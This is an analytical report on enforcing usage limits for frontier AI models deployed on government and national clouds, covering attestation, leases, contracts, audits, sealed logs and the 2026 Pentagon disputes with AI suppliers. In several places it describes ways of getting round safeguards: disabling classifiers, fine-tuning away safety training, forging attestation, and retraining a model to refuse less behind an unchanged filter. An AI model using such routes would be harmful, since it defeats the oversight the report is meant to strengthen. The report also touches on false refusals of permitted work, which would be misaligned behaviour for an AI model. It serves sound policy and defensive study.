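The same prompt can also serve a lawful or an unlawful purpose. Breaking into a company's network is a crime unless the company hired the intruder to test its defences. In its published list of hacking uses, Anthropic says the difference depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5 blocks such requests from everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Biology has the same problem, because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

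Credentials help with some of these cases. Anthropic sells the same weights to the public as Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Mythos 5.1. On the national cloud, measured routing rules could give a hospital's microbiology laboratory a shorter list of banned subjects than other accounts get. The laboratory's credential would show who was asking, but a vetted researcher could still have a bad purpose.

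Filters cannot check how people use an answer after it leaves the TEE. In Bicakci's design, the model's scores go to a panel that decides which grants to fund. The signed record shows which scores the panel received, but it would be the same whether the panel discussed each proposal for an hour or approved 300 scores without reading anything. The software could require a panel member's signature before releasing the next score, but it could not ensure that the member had thought about the previous one.

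### Which policy terms the software can enforce

The national cloud's licence might contain the terms in this table.

| Term | How far software can enforce it | What it can check | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 10,000 requests a day | Mostly | A shared count or signed tickets | Whether the requests were worth making |
| Only staff of named ministries and hospitals | Mostly, if the issuers are honest | Credentials | Whether staff pass on other people's questions |
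| No help with biological or chemical weapons | Partly | Prompts and answers | Whether harmless parts belong to one harmful task |
| No attacks on computer systems | Partly | Prompts and answers | Whether the target's owner gave permission |
| No users of certain nationalities | Only through credentials | A nationality recorded by the issuer | Whether the record is right |
| No training of rival models on the answers | Slightly | Unusually large volumes of requests | What happens to saved answers |
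| A person must review each decision | Slightly | A signed approval | Whether the person read the case |
| No fully automated decisions about benefits | Mostly not | A declared purpose | What another program does with the answer |
| No surveillance of political opponents | Mostly not | Openly worded requests | Why a ministry wants a summary |

Licence terms that restrict content work best when the content is rare and dangerous. Few lawful users need a complete recipe for a nerve agent, so a classifier can block it without knowing who is asking. But surveillance and benefits decisions use the same summaries, translations and lists as ordinary office work, so they are harder to detect from content alone.

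A license term that seems easy to check may depend on a fact nobody has recorded. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. An owner should therefore find out who can supply each fact needed to check a term before making that term a condition of releasing the key.

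The owner can sometimes replace a vague term with a narrower one that software can check. For example, instead of forbidding surveillance, the licence could let each account summarise letters from at most 50 named citizens a day. That would slow down a ministry that wanted to screen thousands of people for their political views, but also the office that answers the ministry's post. The ministry could also get around the limit by removing the names before sending the letters to the model.

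## What can contracts and audit rights do that technical enforcement cannot?

A contract can forbid a purpose that no software on the machine can detect, such as a ministry's screening of political opponents. Audit rights let the model owner look for evidence outside the machine, in the ministry's files, emails and invoices. But a contract does little until someone notices a breach. Confidential computing makes breaches harder to notice, because it hides prompts from the owner's auditor as well as from the operator.

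### What the owner can put in writing

The AI company licenses its model to the national cloud, but the ministries and hospitals write the prompts. The licence must therefore require the national cloud to impose the same restrictions on its customers. Amazon Web Services does this on Bedrock, where it sells access to other companies' models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records a clause under which Bedrock customers "must comply with all terms and conditions applicable to the third-party models".

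Contract terms can be much broader than any filter. Microsoft (2025) says its terms forbid use "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". A court could decide whether a ministry had broken that rule, even though an engineer could not turn it into a category list for a classifier.

A contract can also permit work that a filter would wrongly block. AWS cites as examples police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes about patients in crisis. If the AI company loosens the routing rules for a hospital laboratory, the contract can make the hospital responsible for how its staff use the model.

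The remaining terms help the owner find and respond to a breach. An invented extract from the national cloud's licence shows what they might look like.

```
 4  Nobody may use the model to identify or rank people by
    political opinion.
 9  The operator reports a suspected breach, an opened machine or
    a lost credential within 72 hours.
11  Each ministry keeps records of how it uses the answers for
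    two years.
12  An independent auditor may inspect the machines and these
    records at 24 hours' notice.
15  The owner may suspend an account on reasonable suspicion, and
    gives its reasons within 5 days.
16  The owner may treat a refused inspection as a breach.
18  The owner may end the licence after a serious breach, and the
    party at fault pays for the audit and for other losses.
```

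Real terms can be looser about inspection. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves only the right to "request information about your use of Amazon Bedrock" when its systems detect a possible violation. It emails the request and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or is "non-responsive". AWS can therefore suspend a customer who never answers without having to prove misuse. Clause 16 gives the AI company a similar power, which matters more on confidential machines because the customer may hold the only readable evidence.

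Damages work well for measurable losses, such as the cost of an audit, but poorly for stolen weights. If the national cloud pays $20 million a year for a model that cost several hundred million to train, it may be unable to cover the loss, and paying damages would not recover the stolen copy.

### Contract and attestation compared

| | Contract and audit | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Anything that leaves a record or a witness, including the purpose of a request | Measured software or settings that differ from the approved ones |
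| How soon | Often weeks or months later, after a complaint or a news report | Before the key service releases the key, and again at each lease renewal |
| What counts as proof | Documents, invoices and testimony, which a court or arbitrator weighs | A valid signature and matching hashes |
| What remedy follows | Suspension, termination, damages or a court order | The machine gets no key or no new lease |
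| When the other side is a state | Immunity may protect its property, and it may refuse inspectors | The refusal works the same way, but the state may be able to break the hardware |
| When the other side is abroad | The owner may need a foreign court to enforce a judgment or award | Distance makes no difference to the check |

Enforcing a contract against a foreign operator is manageable. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so the AI company would probably choose arbitration over its home courts. Enforcing a contract against a foreign government is harder. Many countries let their courts hear commercial claims against foreign governments but usually protect property used for public purposes, so the AI company might win an award against a ministry and find nothing to seize. It could still let the ministry's lease expire, which doesn't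 require a court.

On an ordinary partner cloud, a model's owner needs the operator's cooperation even to withdraw access. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access for Bedrock's users (InfoQ, 2026). AWS complied, but an operator in a dispute with the owner might not.

### Who watches for misuse on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

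Model owners who sell through large clouds already have to divide the monitoring with the operator. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets terms for its most capable models on every cloud that offers them. Real-time classifiers check all traffic. By default, prompts and answers must also be kept for at least 30 days so that automated systems can look for misuse that shows up only across many requests.

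| Model and cloud | What is kept | Who may review it | Who can get an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | Eligible customers who ask AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems, and its staff for flagged traffic | Customers whom Anthropic finds eligible |
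| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | All prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | Automated safety systems by default | Customers whom Anthropic finds eligible |

In June, AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock only to customers who agreed to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. The security firm Securosis objected that this made AWS a mere "passthrough". By October, as AWS's *Data retention* explains, AWS reviewed the data itself and shared nothing with model providers. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access, and Bedrock rejects requests from accounts that forbid such review.

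Software enforces this contract term, but AWS runs the software, and Anthropic relies on AWS to review honestly. AWS has little reason to hide one customer's misuse. The national cloud might have a strong reason to hide misuse if the customer were the ministry that funds it, so the AI company should be more reluctant to accept that cloud as the reviewer.

Exemptions go mainly to organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make retention difficult. Anthropic currently lets eligible organisations use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". On Bedrock, this exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on 31 December 2026.

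Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The records are still kept, but the customer can store them in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything.

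AWS goes further with customised versions of its own Nova models that customers deploy themselves. Its monitoring of these models is fully automated, and no person reviews prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows how far an operator can check customers' conduct using contract terms and its own business records. Fortune reported that in May, nearly three months after an Associated Press investigation, Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and it found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It also said it could not see what customers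 did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes a system that let the unit's officers collect, replay and analyse millions of calls a day. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a new review.

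The reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbid that in such an investigation. The records they examined supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services concerned.

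Microsoft could act without reading any recordings because it had usage records, a specific allegation and a contract that let it stop the service. But it needed the allegation first, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. In a shareholder proposal, the peace and justice group IPJC (2026) criticised the company because journalists, rather than its own checks, had found the misuse.

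Employees were also an imperfect source of information. Davies and Abraham report that senior managers worried some staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew. An owner that relies on interviews with an operator's staff would have the same problem.

The remedy was also limited. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. It describes changes the company has made since the inquiry, including stricter review before national security contracts, periodic checks on how customers' work has changed, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

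Cutting off a service can harm lawful work. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes court filings from the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israeli authorities told the FBI that they had been unable to access the original recordings of his calls since September 2025. Copies exist, and no court had ruled them inadmissible. A licence could prevent some of this harm by giving the customer a supervised way to retrieve its records after a suspension.

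Attestation would probably not have exposed the surveillance. The storage and translation software could have been exactly what Microsoft had approved, and a single transcript does not show that someone is recording millions of calls. The AI company would also start with less evidence than Microsoft had, because it does not bill the ministries for storage and employs nobody at the national cloud.

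### Auditing without reading the prompts

Microsoft chose not to open its customer's files, but on the national cloud the AI company could not read the prompts even if the licence allowed it. The attestation logs in NVIDIA's design also omit prompts and answers, so an auditor with the complete log could show which classifier was on machine 14 when it launched on 7 October, but not what anyone had asked the model.

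Gloria Z proposes auditing how the software handles data instead of the data itself. The analysis, from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives the author's own views. An outside auditor would request an attestation from every deployment and check that the approved code includes the required filters, access controls and logs. Gloria Z suggests the same method could verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance, but that seems too optimistic when the misuse consists of ordinary summaries.

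The TEE could report monthly totals, such as the number of requests and flags per ministry. At the false-positive rate of 0.05% assumed earlier, a ministry that makes 200,000 lawful requests a month should produce about 100 false flags, and the total would usually fall between 80 and 120. A total of 180 would justify some questions, but ten prohibited requests would be too few to distinguish from random variation. The totals should cover large groups, since a count for a ward with two doctors could reveal what one of them asked.

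Anthropic's scheme sends alerts to the customer, which makes sense when a thief has stolen the customer's credentials. But if a minister ordered the misuse, the ministry would receive the warnings about itself and could ignore them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that gives OpenAI the category and severity of each alert but no content. The customer gets the full alert and can disclose more in an appeal. This division is probably better for the national cloud, with an independent auditor also receiving the category.

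OpenAI had not published the technical details of Private Safety Processing when it previewed the system in August. As The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted, outsiders therefore could not check that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the prompts. Attested monitoring software with published code would let them check this.

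Most alerts would still be wrong, since the classifier in the earlier example produced 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. Gloria Z suggests passing flagged text to another private system that makes the moderation decision. If a larger model inside a TEE reviewed the flags, kept 90% of the correct ones and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 250 false flags would remain. The auditor would have about 336 cases to consider instead of 5,095, and roughly a quarter of the flags would be right instead of 2%.

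The TEE can keep sealed logs by encrypting each prompt and answer and letting the operator store the result. The parties open a record only for a reason the contract accepts. To prevent one party from opening it alone, the software can split the decryption key. It treats the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a*, and defines *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*. It then gives *f*(1) to the AI company, *f*(2) to the country's data protection authority, and *f*(3) to the auditor.

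Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, *s*, which is its value at *x* = 0. If *s* = 7 and the slope *a* = 3, the shares at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. The AI company and the auditor hold 10 and 16 between them, a rise of 6 over two steps, so they can calculate that the slope is 3 and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. One share alone is consistent with every possible key. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key.

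The suspected ministry should not hold a key share that the others need, because it could then block the inquiry. The AI company should contribute its share without receiving the text, which only the auditor needs to read. A separate key for each account and day would let the auditor open three days of one clerk's work without opening any patient's record.

The operator could still delete a sealed file. A chain of hashes, as in KNOX, would reveal the deletion, and the software could refuse to renew the lease until the operator restored the file. But sealed logs create a new store of sensitive text, and anyone who broke the TEE could steal the keys before the software split them. That is a good reason to delete records after 30 days unless someone has opened an inquiry.

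The banks and hospitals that Anthropic consulted wanted their own staff to review alerts, because the law restricts who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports and similar material. When the customer itself is the suspect, an independent auditor cleared by the ministries and trusted by the AI company could review the alerts instead. The auditor could also interview staff and compare the sealed records with the ministry's own files, which a program in the TEE cannot do.

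Gloria Z warns that routine checks weaken over time as people neglect updates, ignore revoked keys and accept signature checks that verify nothing. The contract can counter this by naming who must repeat each check, setting a date and requiring a written result.

### A dispute on the national cloud

Suppose a newspaper reports that the interior ministry has been using the model to pick out critics among people who write to the ministry. The ministry says it uses the model only to summarise letters so it can answer them faster.

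| Day | What happens | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The newspaper publishes the report | A source inside the ministry |
| 1 | The AI company orders the ministry's records kept, and the software stops deleting them | A preservation clause, and a signed instruction in the next lease |
| 3 | The counts show that 30 accounts summarised about 26,000 letters in a month, compared with 3,000 in a normal month | Totals from the TEE |
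| 10 | The attestation log shows that all twenty machines ran the approved software | Signed records of each launch and lease |
| 20 | The auditor opens the records of those 30 accounts | Two shares of each key |
| 25 | The auditor finds a list of critics in the ministry's files, with wording from the summaries | The inspection clause |
| 30 | The AI company suspends the ministry's accounts, and the hospitals keep the model | The suspension clause, and new routing rules |

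The order to keep the records comes first because the software deletes them after 30 days. Microsoft took 50 days from the Guardian's article to its announcement. If an inquiry took that long, every record from before the article would be gone by the end unless someone had stopped the deletion.

The attestation log protects the national cloud here because it contains no sign that the operator switched off a safeguard, so the AI company can direct its claim at the ministry. The same log could count against the operator in another case, for example by recording the launch that failed after the technician raised the classifier's threshold. An arbitrator could accept that record as proof of what happened and still decide, after reading the microbiologists' complaints, that the technician had made an honest mistake.

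Both sides need to trust the log for this to work. The AI company runs the key service, so the national cloud could accuse it of adding or removing entries. If the two exchanged the log's latest hash each day, neither could later change an earlier entry unnoticed. The licence should also specify how an arbitrator treats a signed attestation. A sensible rule would be to accept it unless one side shows that an attacker could have had the chip's signing key. That exception is needed because cheap interposers have made forgery possible.

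If the ministry refuses to open its files, the AI company can suspend the accounts under clause 16 without proving what the summaries were for. The ministry may have a lawful reason to refuse, such as a secrecy law that overrides the licence. The parties should look for such conflicts before signing. If the auditor could never inspect certain work, the AI company should license the model for that work only if the company is willing to rely on the ministry's word.

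## Who controls the safeguards when the customer is a government?

A company that dislikes a filter can complain or buy another model, but a government can also ban the supplier or threaten to force it to deliver the model without restrictions. In 2026 the US government did both to Anthropic. Attestation can prove which filter is running on a government's machines, but the government and the supplier still have to agree on whose filter it is. Three AI companies each handled this differently for the US military.

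### Three arrangements with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company would build military prototypes for up to $200 million, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

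Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security customers, through partners' platforms. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused to drop those two prohibitions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a status Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems.

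The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about a classified deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

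In April, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that after deployment it cannot operate any classifier, see how the military uses the model, or disable the model. It said the deployed weights are static, so it can change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the government tests before use.

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other safeguards around the model. The company deploys only in the cloud, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". An addition on 2 March rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from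 brokers, and requires a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the NSA can use the service.

OpenAI also says its limits will hold even if the government later loosens the law, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023), but it cites the surveillance statutes, which Congress can amend, only by name and year of enactment.

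Google's April agreement is known mainly from press reports. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage". The contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful government use. Bullock also cautioned that less of OpenAI's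 contract is public, so unpublished clauses may weaken its assurances too.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The company's statement, with extracts from the contract | Press reports of the contract | Court filings and undisputed facts |
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, with stated limits | Any lawful purpose | Anthropic's own policy, with two firm prohibitions |
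| Filter on the model | Classifiers that OpenAI runs | Safety settings and filters | A monitor that scores prompts but cannot block them |
| Who can have the filter changed | OpenAI | The government, on request | Nobody at Anthropic after delivery |
| What the company sees of the use | Cleared staff are involved, to an unstated extent | Not reported | Nothing |

### A document asking for "minimal refusal rates"

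In September, The Intercept published Pentagon contract documents obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In one of them, revision P00003 of OpenAI's 2025 contract, the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the revision that day.

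OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the phrase. OpenAI says the document is an early draft, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation.

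The public evidence doesn't settle which version the two sides signed, but by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording. The request also concerns refusals, and a classifier's hash would not reveal whether those had changed, because many come from the model's training. OpenAI could train a model to refuse less and run it behind an unchanged classifier without contradicting its statement that it supplies no models with their "guardrails off". To show that refusals have not changed, an owner would have to publish a test of them and attest the hash of the tested weights.

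### What attested key release would have added

The public accounts of these deployments, including OpenAI's statement and the description of Claude Gov that Anthropic gave the appeals court, don't mention attestation. Some of the deployments may still use undisclosed attestation, because the Pentagon redacted many of the papers it released, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified contracts in September.

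How much key release would help OpenAI would depend on who runs the machines, and OpenAI's statement does not name the cloud's operator. If the operator is another company or the government, its staff might be able to disable a classifier that OpenAI believes is running. Key release would stop the model from starting without the approved classifier, but it would not make the classifier better at recognising surveillance. OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its limits this way therefore seems too strong.

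OpenAI also argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must keep operating after it loses its connection. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them over a network, so the limit depends on what the military connects to the model. Attestation could restrict the model to a list of permitted connections, though this would only work if the machines at the other end did not pass its answers on.

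In Google's arrangement, key release would enforce whatever filter the government had asked for, and Google would still have no veto. If the Pentagon wanted a higher blocking threshold, Google would approve the new file's hash, and the key service would release the key as before. Both sides would gain a signed, dated record of each change, which a congressional committee with the right clearances could use to check when the filter changed without relying on either side's memory.

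Anthropic's arrangement would have changed the most. A required classifier could have blocked some openly worded requests for mass surveillance of Americans, which Claude Gov's monitor only scored. The classifier couldn't have determined whether a person had approved a strike. A lease would also have let Anthropic shut the model off, which it told the court it could not do.

### An off switch as a legal liability

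The Pentagon justified its label for Anthropic with a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's best answer was that it could do neither. The government later backed away from the claim. On 27 August the California court ruled that the label was unlawful under one procurement statute and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

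If Claude Gov had needed a lease to run, Anthropic could have stopped every copy by declining to renew it, and Michael's memo would have been partly right. A model owner who wants to require a filter without holding that power could build the classifier permanently into the software image, leave out the lease, and put the key service on the customer's site so that the customer can restart the model without outside permission. The military could then run the model indefinitely, but the owner could no longer replace a classifier that attackers had learned to evade.

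Even that might not satisfy a customer who distrusts the supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's decision under a second statute. At the hearing in May, the judges were already thinking beyond the deployed model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, saying it hardly mattered whether the worry was today's model or the one "everyone knows they will need three months from now". Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

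Attestation addresses one part of this worry well. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before they use it, and a matching hash would prove that the weights now running are the ones they tested. It would not show what those weights might do in a situation the tests missed, and it could not make the supplier deliver another model or one that the customer likes.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

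### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote this after a ruling for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Voters have no say over who runs an AI company, whereas they can remove a president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

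There is also a practical argument against requiring the owner to sign each change to a filter. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role, and the California court found no evidence of one beyond the usage policy itself. But any owner who has to sign each change will face the same complaint, because an officer whose urgent request is wrongly blocked at night cannot wait for two employees of the AI company to approve a new classifier threshold.

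False refusals happen in government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. A military unit under attack could not wait for such a fix the way a public health agency usually can.

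Owners reply that they know the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not on a judgement of military operations. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where one error could kill soldiers or civilians. Makers of other equipment give similar warnings, but they don't usually keep a means of enforcing them.

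Owners also argue that "lawful" is too weak a limit. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can already legally buy commercial data on Americans and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. An owner who permits any lawful use therefore permits this one, unless the contract separately forbids it, as OpenAI's March addition does.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim in its petition that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the ruling stands, suppliers will probably become more reluctant to insist on any technical or contractual limit. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns. That competition may have weakened Anthropic's position more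 than its lack of a technical control did.

The two sides may not be far apart on the subjects where a content filter works best, such as biological and chemical weapons, because few governments need to defend a general right to ask a chatbot for help making nerve agents.

### National clouds outside the United States

Other governments are buying American models for domestic clouds too. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced a service for Germany's public sector. It was to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. Two months later, Google agreed to supply NATO's communications agency with an air-gapped version of its cloud.

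Local hosting determines where the data stays and whose staff can access the machines, but not who approves the classifier. In the German arrangement, one American company supplies the model, another supplies the cloud technology, and a German company operates the service. Any of the three could run a filter. Google's on-premises Gemini comes with tools to detect harmful content, but those tools are a condition of use only if the model will not start without them.

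A foreign customer also depends on the supplier's government. In June, an order from the US government led Anthropic to suspend two models. The government could similarly order an AI company not to renew a foreign ministry's lease, even if both parties wanted to continue. It might also try to make the company change its filter. Before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

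A second signature on each classifier bundle would protect the national cloud against a forced change of filter, but not against an expired lease.

| Arrangement | Who can loosen the filter | Who can stop the model | What happens if the two sides fall out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's filter, with a lease | The owner | The owner or the operator | The model stops when the lease ends |
| Both sides sign each update, with a lease | Both together | The owner or the operator | Updates stop first, then the model |
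| Fixed filter, no lease, key service on site | Nobody | The operator | The model runs on with an ageing filter |
| Filter changed at the government's request | The government, through the owner | The operator, and the owner if there is a lease | The owner may refuse to sign, in breach of contract |
| Openly published weights | The operator | The operator | The current model keeps working |

The parties could also divide the filter by subject. The AI company would sign a list covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the country's government would sign a separate list covering matters of national law, such as the handling of health records. The measured software would apply both. The AI company should be able to read the government's list before approving it, because a government could use its list to block criticism of itself in a service for the public.

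### Open weights as a way out

A government that fears being cut off can avoid that risk by running a model whose weights anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for open models from the perspective of countries that cannot train leading models themselves. It cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes argues that if these countries cannot get open models, they will send their data to foreign providers or use AI through informal channels that nobody supervises.

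The evidence for that shift is suggestive. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but employees who use a banned chatbot are a poor guide to what a health ministry would do if it could license a model only with a filter attached.

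The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, so one could object that the shortage will pass. Gomes replies that training remains concentrated, and that cheap access through a foreign company's service only changes what a country depends on. Downloading the weights removes the risk of a sudden shutdown, but a government still depends on someone else to train the next model, which is the difficulty Judge Katsas raised about the Pentagon.

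The paper accepts that users can strip the safeguards from open weights, but points out that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers upload, close their accounts or withdraw the service, whereas a developer can do none of this once someone else has a copy of the weights.

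Gomes would move the controls from the weights to the chips. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant module that checks a licence, much as in Petrie's design for export controls. The paper proposes three rules to start with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of large training runs.
2. The most capable models run only as attested copies that operators cannot duplicate.
3. Chips report regularly that they comply, and a missed report restricts what they can do without shutting them down at once.

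Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would help run the checks, so a country would not have to rely on an American company or on Washington. This addresses the fear of being cut off better than a supplier's lease does. The scheme would require chip makers and rival governments to cooperate on a larger scale than they have so far, and chips without the module would stay in use for years.

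The second rule is also hard to reconcile with open weights. If anyone can download a model, they can run it on an older chip that doesn't perform any checks. The developer would have to encrypt the weights to restrict the model to attested copies. For the most capable models, Gomes's proposal therefore resembles licensed weights, with an international body in place of the owner. None of the three rules requires a safety classifier, so the governments in charge would still have to agree on one.

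In the meantime, the national cloud could license the better model and keep an open one ready in case of a shutdown. During a dispute, the hospitals would have to use a somewhat worse model, but they could keep working. A short lease would then worry the government less and give the AI company less leverage. But requests that the licensed model refused could go straight to the open one.
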